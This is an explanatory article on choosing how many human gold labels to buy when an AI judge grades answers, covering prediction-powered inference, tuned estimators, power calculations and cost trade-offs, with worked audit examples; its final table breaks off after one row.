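# How many human labels to buy when an AI judge is cheap

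## Why human labels are still needed, and what sets their number

An AI judge is a language model that reads a question and another AI system's answer and returns a verdict, often just pass or fail. Developers use judges because they can grade millions of answers in minutes, while human review is slow and expensive, especially when only an expert can tell a sound answer from a plausible one. But judges make mistakes, and the mistakes tend to be in the same direction. Evaluators who need a trustworthy score therefore also buy a smaller set of human verdicts and use them to correct the judge's score. Deciding how many to buy is a study design problem, much like choosing the number of patients for a clinical trial.

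A gold label is a human verdict on one item, treated as the truth. A judge label is the cheap score that the AI model gives the same item. The quantity to estimate is the average gold label over all items of interest, including the many that no human will read. If a pass is coded as 1 and a fail as 0, this average is the share of items that humans would pass. Treating the human as right by definition is a convention. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, acknowledges that it is a pragmatic one in many clinical settings, because the raters' reliability is itself uncertain.

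Consider an audit of an assistant that answers questions from the public. Its operators believe that it is right on about 80% of them. The auditor wants the true share to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, which means an interval of plus or minus 3 points from a procedure whose intervals contain the true share 95 times in 100. If humans label n answers drawn at random and nobody uses a judge, the interval extends 1.96 × √(σ²/n) to either side of the average. Here σ² is the variance of the gold labels, a measure of how much they differ from one answer to the next. For pass/fail labels it equals the pass rate times the fail rate, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Setting the half-width to 0.03 and solving for n gives

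n = 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.03² ≈ 683.

So the audit costs about 683 gold labels without a judge.

### A bias that more judge calls leave in place

Suppose the auditor's judge passes 95% of the answers that humans pass (its sensitivity) and fails 60% of the answers that humans fail (its specificity). Of every 100 answers, humans pass 80, and the judge passes 76 of those. It also passes 8 of the 20 that humans fail. Its pass rate is therefore 84%, four points too high and already outside the auditor's margin.

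Collecting more judge labels does not correct the bias from the judge's leniency, because a larger sample reduces only random sampling error. With 1,000 judge labels, the usual 95% interval runs from about 81.7% to 86.3%. With 100,000, it runs from 83.8% to 84.2%, which looks far more precise, but both intervals miss the true value of 80%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, call this shortcut imputation, meaning that the analyst treats the predictions as gold-standard measurements. It also raises the rate of false positives in statistical tests, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) point out in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. If a contract required the assistant to be right more than 82% of the time, 10,000 calls to this judge would almost certainly appear to show that it was.

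Many teams collect some human labels, but only to decide whether the judge is good enough to use alone. Kim describes the routine, in which experts rate a convenience sample, someone computes how often the judge agrees with them, and the human ratings are dropped from the analysis if agreement is high enough. Agreement, the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict, is the wrong measure because it doesn't show whether the judge's errors cancel out. The judge in the audit agrees with humans on 88 answers in 100. Its 12 errors are 8 wrongful passes and 4 wrongful fails, which leaves a bias of 4 extra passes per 100 answers. A judge with 6 errors of each kind would have the same agreement and no bias. The human labels that reveal the bias can also correct it if they are kept in the estimate.

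### The corrected estimate

The repair takes three steps. The judge scores a large number N of answers, and the auditor takes its average. Humans label a separate random sample of n answers, which the judge scores as well. The auditor then averages the differences, gold label minus judge label, over those n answers and adds the result to the judge's average:

corrected estimate = (average judge label on the N answers) + (average of gold label minus judge label on the n answers).

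Suppose the judge passes 84.0% of 10,000 answers. On another 500 answers, the judge passes 425 and humans pass 403, a difference of −22 in 500, or −4.4 points. Adding this difference to 84.0% gives a corrected estimate of 79.6%. Researchers call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI) and the −4.4-point correction the rectifier.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge makes it noisier. A random sample of answers has, in expectation, the same average judge error as the full set, so the correction removes that error. This holds only if the n answers are a random draw from the same population as the N and the judge is fixed before the labels come in. If an auditor rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches the 500 human verdicts, the judge will differ less from humans on those 500 answers than on the rest. The auditor can avoid this problem by using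 one set of labeled answers to adjust the judge and a separate set to correct it.

A comparison between two groups needs a separate correction for each group. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, examines the case where an analyst computes a single correction from all the labels pooled together. That correction cancels out of the comparison, so any difference in the judge's error between the groups stays in the result. If the judge overrates an old version of the assistant by one point and a new version by four, the estimated improvement will be three points too high, however many labels are pooled.

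The precision of the corrected estimate depends on two sources of noise:

variance = (variance of gold minus judge) / n + (variance of the judge labels) / N.

Judge calls are cheap, so N can be large and the second term small. Reducing the first term is expensive because it takes more gold labels. This term contains the variance of the differences in place of σ², so the judge saves labels if the differences vary less than the gold labels. In the audit, the variance is 0.118 for the differences and 0.16 for the gold labels, so the judge does save labels. The auditor would still need about 505 gold labels even with unlimited judge calls.

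### The tuned estimate and its variance

With a weaker judge the correction can do harm. Take one that passes 85% of right answers and fails only half of the wrong ones. It still agrees with humans on 78% of answers, but the differences now have a variance of about 0.22, and the auditor would need some 937 gold labels to reach the same precision, against 683 with no judge at all. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, set out to fix this defect in the original method. Their remedy is a weight λ on the judge's contribution:

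tuned estimate = (average gold label on the n answers) + λ × (average judge label on the N answers − average judge label on the n answers).

The bracket compares the judge's pass rate on the answers that humans read with its pass rate on all the others. In the example, the judge passed 85.0% of the 500 and 84.0% of the 10,000, which suggests that the 500 happened to be slightly easier and that the human average of 80.6% is probably a little high. Setting λ = 1 subtracts the full percentage point and gives the corrected estimate, 79.6%, while setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight lies in between for most judges, and a short calculation finds it.

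Write v for the variance of the judge labels and c for their covariance with the gold labels, which is large when the two rise and fall together. The variance of the tuned estimate is then

σ²/n + λ²v(1/n + 1/N) − 2λc/n.

The first term is the noise of the human average alone. The second is noise that the judge brings in, and it grows with the square of the weight. The third is what the analyst gets back because judge and human labels on the same n answers move together. Differentiating with respect to λ and setting the result to zero gives the best weight,

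λ = c / (v(1 + n/N)).

Putting that weight back into the variance, and using the fact that the squared correlation ρ² equals c²/(σ²v), leaves

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N)).

This expression determines how many gold labels are needed. In it, σ²/n is the variance that n gold labels would give with no judge, and N is the number of further items that only the judge scored. The squared correlation ρ² is the share of the variation in gold labels that judge labels account for. It is 0 for a judge whose scores are unrelated to human verdicts and 1 for one that tracks them perfectly. Even a large constant error in the judge's scores doesn't lower ρ², and the correction removes that error from the estimate.

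The auditor's judge has a ρ² of about 0.36, given its sensitivity, its specificity and the 80% pass rate. With 500 human labels and 10,000 further judge labels, the best weight is about 0.62 and the tuned estimate is 80.0%. The expected half-width is 3.5 points for the human labels alone, 3.1 for the corrected estimate and 2.8 for the tuned estimate, which is the only one that meets the target.

In practice the analyst has to estimate λ from the same labels used in the average. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang showed in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) that, for a closely related estimator, this introduces a bias of order 1/n, which soon becomes negligible beside random error of order 1/√n. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated PPI++ with 10,000 machine-scored items and three levels of prediction noise. The tuned version was essentially never worse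 than either human labels alone or the full correction. It clearly beat both at moderate noise and fell back to the human average when the predictions were very noisy.

### Why the number never falls below a floor

A rearrangement of the same variance shows what each kind of label can do:

variance = σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + σ²ρ²/(n + N).

The judge tracks a share ρ² of the variation. This part is averaged over every item the judge has scored, so the auditor can shrink it as far as they like by making more calls. The remaining share, 1 − ρ², consists of differences between answers that humans see and the judge misses. Only gold labels carry information about those differences, so the term for this share is divided only by n. With infinitely many judge calls, the second term vanishes and the first is unchanged, so the auditor needs (1 − ρ²) times the human-only number of labels. In the audit that is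 0.64 × 683, or about 437.

The approach to the floor is quick at first and then very slow, as the variance formula gives for the auditor's target of 3 points:

| Answers scored only by the judge | Gold labels needed (about) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 683 |
| 1,000 | 521 |
| 2,000 | 485 |
| 5,000 | 458 |
| 10,000 | 448 |
| 100,000 | 438 |
| no limit | 437 |

The first thousand judge calls replace 162 gold labels. The next 99,000 replace 83.

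The top row holds for every judge, even a perfect one. If the judge scores only the answers that humans have labelled, its verdicts add nothing to the estimate, because we then know the judge's average over the wider population no better than we know the human average. Chaganty and colleagues stress that their method needs automatic scores for many more items than humans label.

Kim derives the same floor from missing-data statistics, counting all judged items together, with or without a human label. If a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge, the floor is 60 with a judge whose ρ² is 0.7, and 2,000 judged items bring the requirement to 65. Kim's figures also show that judging more items helps little when the judge is weak. If a study would need 100 human reviews without a judge, doubling the judged items from 200 to 400 lowers the requirement from 95 to 92 when ρ² is 0.1, and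 from 33 to 25 when it is 0.8.

When the human and the judge both give pass/fail verdicts, a cleverer formula cannot get below the floor. Chen and colleagues identify 1 − ρ² as the efficiency bound for estimating an average, which limits every unbiased method in large samples, and the tuned estimate reaches that bound in the pass/fail case. Scores on a finer scale leave some room for improvement, since the relation between score and human verdict may be curved and a single weight λ treats it as straight. Otherwise, an auditor who wants to go lower needs a judge that correlates better with human verdicts, or a more selective way than random sampling to choose the answers humans read.

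A judge can save at most a fraction ρ² of the human labels, so the floor is higher than the correlation itself might suggest. The auditor's judge has a correlation of 0.6 with human verdicts and saves at most 36% of the labels. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of about 0.71, as Chaganty and colleagues calculated, and cutting it by 90% requires about 0.95.

### Origins in survey sampling

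The problem is much older than language models. In the 1930s Friedman and Wilcox asked the statistician Jerzy Neyman about household surveys, and his 1938 solution reappears in Neyman (1952), *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability*. A government wants to know how much families spend on food. Measuring this takes a long interview with a trained enumerator, so the budget covers few families. A cheap question about a characteristic correlated with food spending plays the role of the AI judge. In Neyman's double sampling, also called two-phase sampling, the government asks a large sample of families the cheap question, sorts them into classes by their answers, and sends enumerators to a few families in each class.

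Neyman used an invented population to show that whether double sampling reduces variance depends on how much cheaper the cheap question is than an interview. When an interview cost four times as much as the cheap question, double sampling gave a variance nearly 6% higher than spending the whole budget on interviews. When an interview cost 40 times as much, the interviews-only survey had over 46% more variance than double sampling.

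Later statisticians calculated differences instead of sorting items into classes. Mozer shows that the corrected estimate is algebraically the same as the "difference estimator" that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976, and that the tuned estimate matches the generalized regression estimator in survey textbooks, with λ as the regression coefficient. Mozer thinks newer papers have not fully credited this earlier work, though Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues did name the difference estimator as the source of their estimate of a mean. Their larger contribution was to extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from any machine-learning model. For an audit that estimates a single average, the survey statisticians' results apply almost unchanged.

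The idea entered language-model evaluation separately, before anyone used AI judges at scale. Chaganty and colleagues combined human ratings of summaries and answers with automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by its overlap with a reference text. They used control variates, a method for reducing noise in simulations. They subtracted a scaled, centred version of the metric from each human rating and averaged the results. If the metric costs nothing to run, as they assumed, the variance of their estimate contains the same factor 1 − ρ², plus a term for the inconsistency of individual raters, which no metric can reduce.

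Neyman ended by noting that without some prior knowledge of the population, nobody can tell whether double sampling will beat the plain survey, or how large the two samples should be. That problem remains. For an auditor the missing knowledge is mostly ρ², and there are four responses to not having it. The first is to run a pilot, in which humans and the judge label the same batch of answers, and use the ρ² it yields to fix the number of gold labels in advance. The second is to start from the cost of a judge call relative to a gold label, and choose the n and N that reach the target most cheaply. The third avoids forecasting: the auditor keeps labelling until the interval is narrow enough, using a kind of interval that stays valid however often one checks it. The fourth is to expect the judge to save little whatever the plan, and sceptics who take this view can point to the 7–13% that Chaganty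 and colleagues saved in practice.

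## Fixing the number in advance from a pilot

An auditor with a cheap judge can fix the number of human labels in advance, as medical researchers do with the size of a clinical trial. The researchers state the smallest effect worth detecting, calculate how many patients they need to detect it, and write that number into the protocol before they enrol anyone. For the auditor, the main input to the calculation is the ρ² from a pilot.

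The best argument for this routine is that it removes the temptation to stop labeling when the results look good. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. An auditor who checks the interval after every hundred labels, and stops as soon as the assistant seems to clear some threshold, will declare success too often. If the number is fixed in advance, outsiders can also check afterwards whether the auditor kept to it.

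Calculating the number beforehand also has practical advantages, because expert raters have to be booked and paid, and the calculation can show that a study is too small to answer its question. A team that can afford 200 labels but learns that it needs 400 can accept a wider margin, look for a better judge or drop the study. Kim complains that developers rarely justify the size of the human samples they use to validate judges, and expects regulators of medical AI to want something close to the power calculations in trial protocols.

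Standard sample-size calculators have no input for an AI judge. Chen and colleagues point out that planners who use them either ignore the judge and buy more gold labels than they need, or count its verdicts as gold labels and buy too few.

### Power

The audit's target so far has been an interval of plus or minus 3 points. Many studies are instead designed to answer a yes-or-no question, and their usual target is power, the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size if it exists. Suppose a contract requires the assistant to be right on more than 77% of questions, and the true share is 80%. An audit with the 683 labels needed for a 3-point margin would demonstrate compliance only about half the time, because the estimate falls below 80% in about half of all samples, and an interval extending 3 points below such an estimate includes 77%.

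Planners usually want 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The true difference Δ must then be 2.80 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and the other 0.84 are a cushion that keeps the estimate past that line in 80% of samples. The largest variance the study can tolerate is therefore

S² = (Δ / 2.80)².

Without a judge, a study needs σ²/S² gold labels. For the contract question, that is 0.16 × 2.80² / 0.03², or about 1,396, roughly twice the 683. For an interval with half-width h, the tolerable variance is S² = (h / 1.96)², which gives 683 again. The same formula therefore works for both kinds of study, with only S² changing.

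### The sample-size formula

Chen and colleagues take the number of judged items as given. A clinic has a certain number of images on file and an operator has a certain number of logged conversations, while the scarce resource is the time of the people who can label them. They therefore hold N fixed and look for the smallest n at which the variance of the tuned estimate is no larger than S²:

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N)) ≤ S².

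Multiplying both sides by n(n + N) and collecting terms gives a quadratic in n,

S²n² + (S²N − σ²)n − Nσ²(1 − ρ²) ≥ 0,

and its positive root is the number of gold labels to buy:

n = [σ² − S²N + √((σ² − S²N)² + 4S²Nσ²(1 − ρ²))] / (2S²).

The auditor gets S² from the target, N from the log of answers, σ² from the expected pass rate and ρ² from the pilot. If ρ² is 0, the formula reduces to σ²/S², the number of gold labels needed without a judge. As N grows, the formula approaches (1 − ρ²)σ²/S², the floor derived earlier. Chen and colleagues therefore offer the rule of thumb that, when judged items are plentiful, the judge reduces the number of gold labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to ρ².

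### From sensitivity and specificity to ρ²

Developers seldom report ρ² for a judge. They are more likely to report its sensitivity and specificity, and for pass/fail labels these are enough if the pass rate is also known. Write p for the share of answers that humans pass. The judge's own pass rate is

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p),

its covariance with the gold labels is c = p × (sensitivity − q), and

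ρ² = c² / (p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

The auditor's lenient judge had a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.60 and a ρ² of 0.36. Suppose the auditor uses a separate set of answers to rewrite the judge's prompt and make it stricter, then measures a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 in a fresh pilot. The judge's pass rate is then 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76. The covariance is 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.76) = 0.112, and ρ² is 0.112² / (0.16 × 0.1824), or 0.43.

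Both versions of the judge agree with humans on exactly 88% of answers, so the auditor can't use agreement to choose between them. The agreement rate also overstates how well either version can stand in for a human. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with humans 80% of the time but save no labels.

With the stricter judge and 5,000 further judged answers, the audit needs about 412 gold labels instead of 683. That is a 40% saving, slightly below the rule of thumb's 43%. Unlimited judge calls would reduce the number only to about 390. For the contract question, the same judge and 5,000 answers cut the requirement from 1,396 to about 886. These figures are only as accurate as the pilot's estimate of ρ², and Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. With ρ² at 0.36, the audit would need 458 labels, 46 more than before.

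The formula needs a different input for graded scores, such as marks out of ten. Reports on judges that give such scores often include an R² computed from the squared prediction error, and Chen and colleagues show that this R² is never higher than ρ². An auditor who uses it in the formula may buy more labels than necessary, but using it won't lead them to buy too few.

### Starting from the human-only number

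Kim reaches the same answer from the other end, in a way that suits people who already know how to plan a study with human raters. The planner first does the usual calculation as if humans would review everything, and calls the result n*. The task is then to find a cheaper combination of human reviews and judge ratings with the same variance. Write M for the total number of judged items, including those that humans also review, and π for the labelled share, n/M. If every item has the same chance of human review, the condition is

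1/n* = (1/M) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − ρ²)].

The 1 inside the brackets stands for the variance that would remain if humans reviewed all M items. The other term is the penalty for the reviews that are missing. It grows as the labelled share falls, and it disappears if the judge is perfect. Solving for the number of human reviews gives

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/M).

In Kim's example, where n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70, 2,000 judge ratings require 65 reviews, a labelled share of about 3%. If an investigator can afford 100 reviews, 400 judge ratings are enough, since the formula then requires only 93 reviews. The formula also fits the auditor's case, where an n* of 683, a ρ² of 0.43 and 5,412 judged answers give 412 gold labels. The agreement is exact because Kim's variance is the variance of the tuned estimate, written in different notation.

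The same relation can be used in reverse to find how many human labels a planned study is worth. This number is called the effective sample size, and it equals n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/M)). It came into use in social science, where Broska, Howes and van Loon combined human survey respondents with simulated ones. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), their framework gives the effective sample size of such a mixed study and a suitable mix of the two for a given research budget.

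*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) builds a planning routine for AI evaluation around this quantity. Researchers who have no labels yet take ρ² from an earlier validation of a similar judge, or repeat the calculation over a plausible range. They then aim for at least 30 gold labels for each system under study. Arawjo also simulated how much a judge of given quality adds. At a ρ² of 0.4, adding the judge made the gold labels worth 1.57 times their number on average, and at least 1.36 times. At 0.2, the factor was only 1.06 in the worst setting, which is hardly enough to justify running a judge. Arawjo therefore recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which the auditor's stricter judge just reaches and the lenient one does not.

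### Comparing two models on the same questions

Developers often care less about a model's score than about whether a new version beats the old one. If both versions answer the same questions, the efficient approach is to take the difference between their labels on each question and average the differences. Questions that are easy or hard for both versions then cancel out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions that such a paired comparison needs with no judge involved:

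n = 2.80² × σ_D² / (p_A − p_B)².

Here p_A and p_B are the two pass rates, and σ_D² is the variance of the differences. This variance equals p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) minus twice the covariance of the two versions' labels. σ_D² gets smaller the more the two versions succeed and fail on the same questions.

Even large benchmarks often fall short of this number. Kotawala applied the formula to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions. The benchmarks had too few questions to detect the displayed gap with 80% power for 11 of 40 pairs of models on the leaderboard and for 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten. On one benchmark, two models were 0.46 points apart over 10,042 questions. The difference was just significant by one standard test, but the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect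 a gap of that size with 80% power. The formula for independent samples ignores the pairing and overstated the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

A common shortcut errs in the opposite direction. It takes the sample size that a tool such as G*Power gives for independent groups and multiplies it by one minus the correlation between the two models. With pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 questions, but the correct number is 1,028. The tool's figure is for each of two groups, and the shortcut leaves out half of the variance.

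A judge enters the paired formula much as it enters the one for a single average. Chen and colleagues treat the gold difference on each question as the outcome and the judge's difference as its prediction. The variance becomes

(σ_D²/n) × (1 − ρ_D²N/(n + N)),

where ρ_D² is the squared correlation between the two differences. This can be far from the ρ² for single answers. A planner who has measured how well the judge grades one model can't simply carry the figure over.

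Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a new version of the assistant, which is right on 83% of questions, improves on the old one, which is right on 80%. The human verdicts on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5. Without a judge, 80% power takes about 1,316 questions, each with a gold label for both answers. Using separate questions for each version would take 2,626 per version, or twice as many labels in all. The stricter judge's ρ² for single answers is 0.43 for the old version and 0.40 for the new one, but if its errors on the two answers are independent, its ρ_D² is only 0.26. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what the judge tracked well and keeps the errors of both judge calls. Even with unlimited judging, the paired study would still need about 970 questions. If the judge tended to make the same mistake on both answers, those mistakes would cancel and ρ_D²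 would be higher.

The same weakness appears in real data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) used six datasets from the WMT machine-translation competitions, in which humans and some 30 automatic metrics had scored the output of 11 to 17 systems. Depending on the dataset, the average correlation between metric and human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for single translations and 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between two systems. A correlation of 0.25 saves about 6% of the labels. The averages include crude metrics, so a strong judge would do better, but the correlation was lower for differences than for single scores in 70% to 96% of cases.

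Pairing is still the better design. Gao and colleagues estimated that using separate inputs for the two systems would raise the variance by 11% to 167% when the analysis uses a metric, and by 16% to 181% with human scores alone. In the auditor's comparison, separate questions would need about 1,530 gold labels per version with the judge's help, compared with 970 for the paired study. Gao and colleagues also checked the predicted saving by resampling. They counted the human scores needed to reach 80% power with and without each metric, and the number saved correlated with the predictions at 0.86 to 0.99 across metrics.

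### How closely the formula predicts power

The formula relies on approximations that hold for large samples. To find out where they fail, Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies for each setting and compared the share that detected the effect with the power their formula predicted. The main settings had 20 to 100 gold labels, 200 or 500 additional items judged by the AI, and correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. In comparisons of two groups, predicted and actual power differed by at most 2 percentage points for continuous outcomes and 3 for pass/fail outcomes.

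They also planned a study with 5,000 judged items and a correlation of 0.7 (ρ² = 0.49). The classical design needed 197 gold labels, the original corrected estimate 123 and the tuned estimate 102. All three had close to 80% power in simulation. The tuned estimate needed 48% fewer labels than the classical design, almost exactly the saving that the rule of thumb gives.

The approximation is weakest below about 25 gold labels. With normally distributed outcomes, the error there was still under 4 points. But with pass/fail labels, 20 gold labels and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the formula overstated power by about 10%. Such a judge averages one mistake in 20 answers, but makes none in about a third of samples that size. The analyst then has no mistakes from which to estimate the judge's error, so the estimated variance is too small. The approximation is also less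 accurate for strongly skewed outcomes. When they had a long right tail, predicted and actual power differed by up to 14 points.

Small samples also produce false alarms. Gao and colleagues simulated paired comparisons between equally good systems. With 20 labelled items, the standard test falsely detected a difference in 7% to 12% of cases, above its nominal rate of 5%. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a gap chance alone produces, stayed close to 5%. None of this affects an audit with 412 gold labels, but it does matter if the auditor later wants separate results for twenty languages, because each would rest on about 20 labels.

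The simulations by Chen and colleagues also suggest that judging more than about 10 to 20 items per gold label adds little power. They fixed the gold labels at 50 and varied the pool from 1 to 100 judged items per gold label, and power rose quickly before levelling off in that range. This follows from the variance formula, in which the judge's reduction in variance is a fraction N/(n + N) of its maximum. That fraction is one half when the pool is the same size as the labelled sample, 91% at 10 items per gold label and 95% at 20. The auditor's 5,000 further answers are about 12 for each gold label, so a larger log would add little. Whether judging even that many is worth the money depends on the price of a call.

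### Three biomedical tests

Simulated data satisfy the formula's assumptions, so Chen and colleagues ran a harder test on three medical datasets in which every item already had a true label. They trained predictors on a quarter of each dataset, used 15% as a pilot to plan the number of labels, and drew 500 samples of the planned size from the remaining 60%. They then counted how often they detected the target effect in those samples. The predictors are conventional machine-learning models, but they play the same role as an AI judge. The table shows the best plan for each dataset.

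| Quantity to estimate | Further items with predictions | ρ² | Labels without predictions | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares of two types of pancreatic cell | 500 | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average systolic blood pressure | 2,000 | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 10,000 | 0.03 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

All three plans worked, with power between 81% and 84% on the held-out data. Their savings varied widely, for different reasons.

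In the cell study the predictor was almost perfect, and the rule of thumb would have reduced the labels needed from 785 to about 13. The actual plan needed 306 because there were only 500 further cells. Even with perfect predictions, a sample of fewer than 785 cells can't be as informative as 785 labelled ones, so the study needed at least 285 labels. With 2,000 further cells, the formula gives about 22 labels, though it is no longer reliable with so few labels. A weak predictor, based only on which donor a cell came from, had a ρ² of 0.14 and reduced the labels needed from 785 to 740.

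The rule of thumb held closely for blood pressure. Age, sex, race and body measurements explained about a quarter of the variation between people, and the plan needed about a quarter fewer labels.

The melanoma result is the most instructive for AI audits. Given one image with melanoma and one without, the predictor gave the melanoma the higher score 83% of the time. But only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and a method that detects rare cases fairly well can still have a ρ² close to zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues had noted that the less an outcome varies, the smaller a model's error must be before its predictions help. If the error rate is the same for all items, their formula implies that the untuned correction helps in the audit as long as the judge errs on fewer than about 17% of answers. At a prevalence of 1.8%, the error rate would have to be below about 1.8%, which is the error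 rate of a model that calls every image healthy. Tuning keeps the predictions from making the estimate worse, but it can't make them more correlated with the true labels.

The auditor would face the same problem when looking for rare failures. The next table holds the stricter judge's sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.80, and varies only the share of answers that humans pass.

| Share of answers that humans pass | Agreement | ρ² |
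|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 88.0% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 89.0% | 0.31 |
| 95% | 89.5% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 89.9% | 0.05 |

Further down the table, agreement rises but the judge becomes less useful. Suppose a fail now means that an answer is dangerous, and 10 answers in 1,000 are dangerous. The judge fails 8 of those 10, but it also fails 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only about 7% of its fails are correct, so a fail from the judge is weak evidence that a human would fail the answer too. Estimating the share of dangerous answers to within half a percentage point takes about 1,522 gold labels without the judge and about 1,445 with unlimited calls to it. Catching the last two dangerous answers would hardly reduce the number of labels needed. To raise ρ² to about 0.5, the judge would have to cut its false alarms from one safe answer in 10 to one in 200.

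## Letting prices set the mix of judge calls and human labels

The sample-size formula treats the number of judged answers as fixed and leaves out the cost of judging them. An auditor who pays for every call chooses both the number of gold labels and the number of judge calls, and more of one can replace some of the other. With the stricter judge, whose ρ² is 0.43, the audit reaches its 3-point margin with either 412 gold labels and 5,412 judged answers or 496 gold labels and 1,363 judged answers. At $5 per gold label and $0.02 per judge call, the first plan costs $2,168 and the second costs $2,507. If crowd workers supplied gold labels at $0.20 each, the second plan would be cheaper, at $126 compared with $191 for the first.

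The plan therefore has to account for prices from the start. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for fixing the ratio of expensive to cheap ratings in advance without guidance on what it should be. They optimise both that ratio and the total number of items. If the cheapest plan calls for more answers than the operator's log contains, the fixed-pool formula applies instead.

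### The best labelled share

Let c be the price of a gold label and r the price ratio, so that a judge call costs rc. The judge scores M answers in all, and humans label a share π of them. The total cost is cM(π + r), and the variance of the tuned estimate is (σ²/M) × [(1 − ρ²)/π + ρ²]. Multiplying the two gives

cost × variance = cσ² × (π + r) × [(1 − ρ²)/π + ρ²].

M has dropped out. Judging and labelling twice as many answers doubles the cost and halves the variance, so their product depends only on the mix. The mix with the smallest product is the cheapest way to reach any margin, and it also gives the narrowest margin for any budget. Multiplying out the brackets gives

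1 − ρ² + rρ² + ρ²π + r(1 − ρ²)/π.

Only ρ²π and r(1 − ρ²)/π depend on the labelled share. One rises with π and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best labelled share is therefore

π = √(r(1 − ρ²)/ρ²),

and the cost at that share, relative to buying human labels alone, is

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(rρ²))².

In the audit, r is 0.02/5, or 0.004, and the best share is about 7.3%. That means about 411 gold labels for 5,640 judged answers, at a total cost of $2,170. Human labels alone would cost $3,415, so using the judge saves roughly $1,250, or 37%. The formula leaves out the cost of writing and testing the judge's prompt, which the saving also has to cover.

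Suppose instead that the auditor has only $1,000. Without a judge, it can buy 200 gold labels, which give a margin of 5.5 points. With a judge, the best mix is about 190 gold labels and 2,600 judge calls, which reduces the margin to 4.4 points. Matching that margin with gold labels alone would cost almost $1,580.

Using twice or half the best share adds only about 2.5%, or $54, to the cost of the audit, so a rough estimate of ρ² is enough to choose the mix. The total number of labels is more sensitive to ρ².

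*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule and uses it to check a finished study. At the optimum, expensive labels account for the same share of the budget as of the variance. The audit passes this check because gold labels take 95% of the budget and the term with n in the denominator makes up 95% of the variance. If the variance share were larger than the budget share, the auditor should have bought more labels.

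The experiments in *Causal Judge Evaluation* failed this check. They used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, in place of the human. GPT-5 labelled 5% of the items, too few for the best precision. The study kept the low share because the system rankings were still 94% accurate, at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 throughout.

The same work finds that the best share rises with the square root of the number of systems under comparison, because one set of expensive labels can serve them all. Reusing the labels is safe only if the judge makes the same errors on every system. Otherwise, Mozer's objection to pooled corrections applies.

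### When the judge pays for itself

A judge is worth using if the relative cost is below 1, which means √(1 − ρ²) + √(rρ²) < 1. Write s for √(1 − ρ²), so that ρ² = (1 − s)(1 + s). The condition then simplifies to s < (1 − r)/(1 + r), and squaring both sides gives

ρ² > 4r/(1 + r)².

The margin of error does not appear in this condition, so the same plan is cheaper however precise an answer the auditor wants. A more precise answer costs more under either plan.

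William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977) gives this condition for double sampling with a regression estimate. It also fits Neyman's results for household surveys. Double sampling did worse at a price ratio of one to four, where the threshold for ρ² is 0.64, which few cheap measurements reach. It did better at one to forty, where the threshold is about 0.10.

At the audit's prices the threshold is only 0.016, and even a poor judge clears it. But a judge that clears it may save very little. When the auditor looked for dangerous answers that make up 1% of the total, the judge's ρ² was 0.05. The best mix would then save about 2% of the cost of human labels, which is less than most teams would spend setting up the judge.

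The condition also gives a break-even price for a human label of (1 + s)/(1 − s) times the price of a judge call. For the stricter judge on ordinary answers, this is about 7.2 times the price of a call, or 14 cents. For the dangerous answers, it is 77 times the price of a call, or about $1.54.

### How far prices move the answer

Published examples of label prices are mostly round numbers. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, assume $5 per human answer and $0.01 per model prediction. The glide software tutorial *Cost estimates available* uses $10 and $0.05. The table applies both pairs of prices to the audit. It also includes the base case and three invented cases: a specialist at $50 per label, a crowd worker at $0.20 per label, and a judge that costs $1 per answer because it does lengthy research before each verdict. All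 rows use a ρ² of 0.43 and a margin of 3 points.

| Price of a gold label | Price of a judge call | Gold labels | Judged answers | Cost of the best mix | Cost of human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.02 | 411 | 5,640 | $2,170 | $3,415 |
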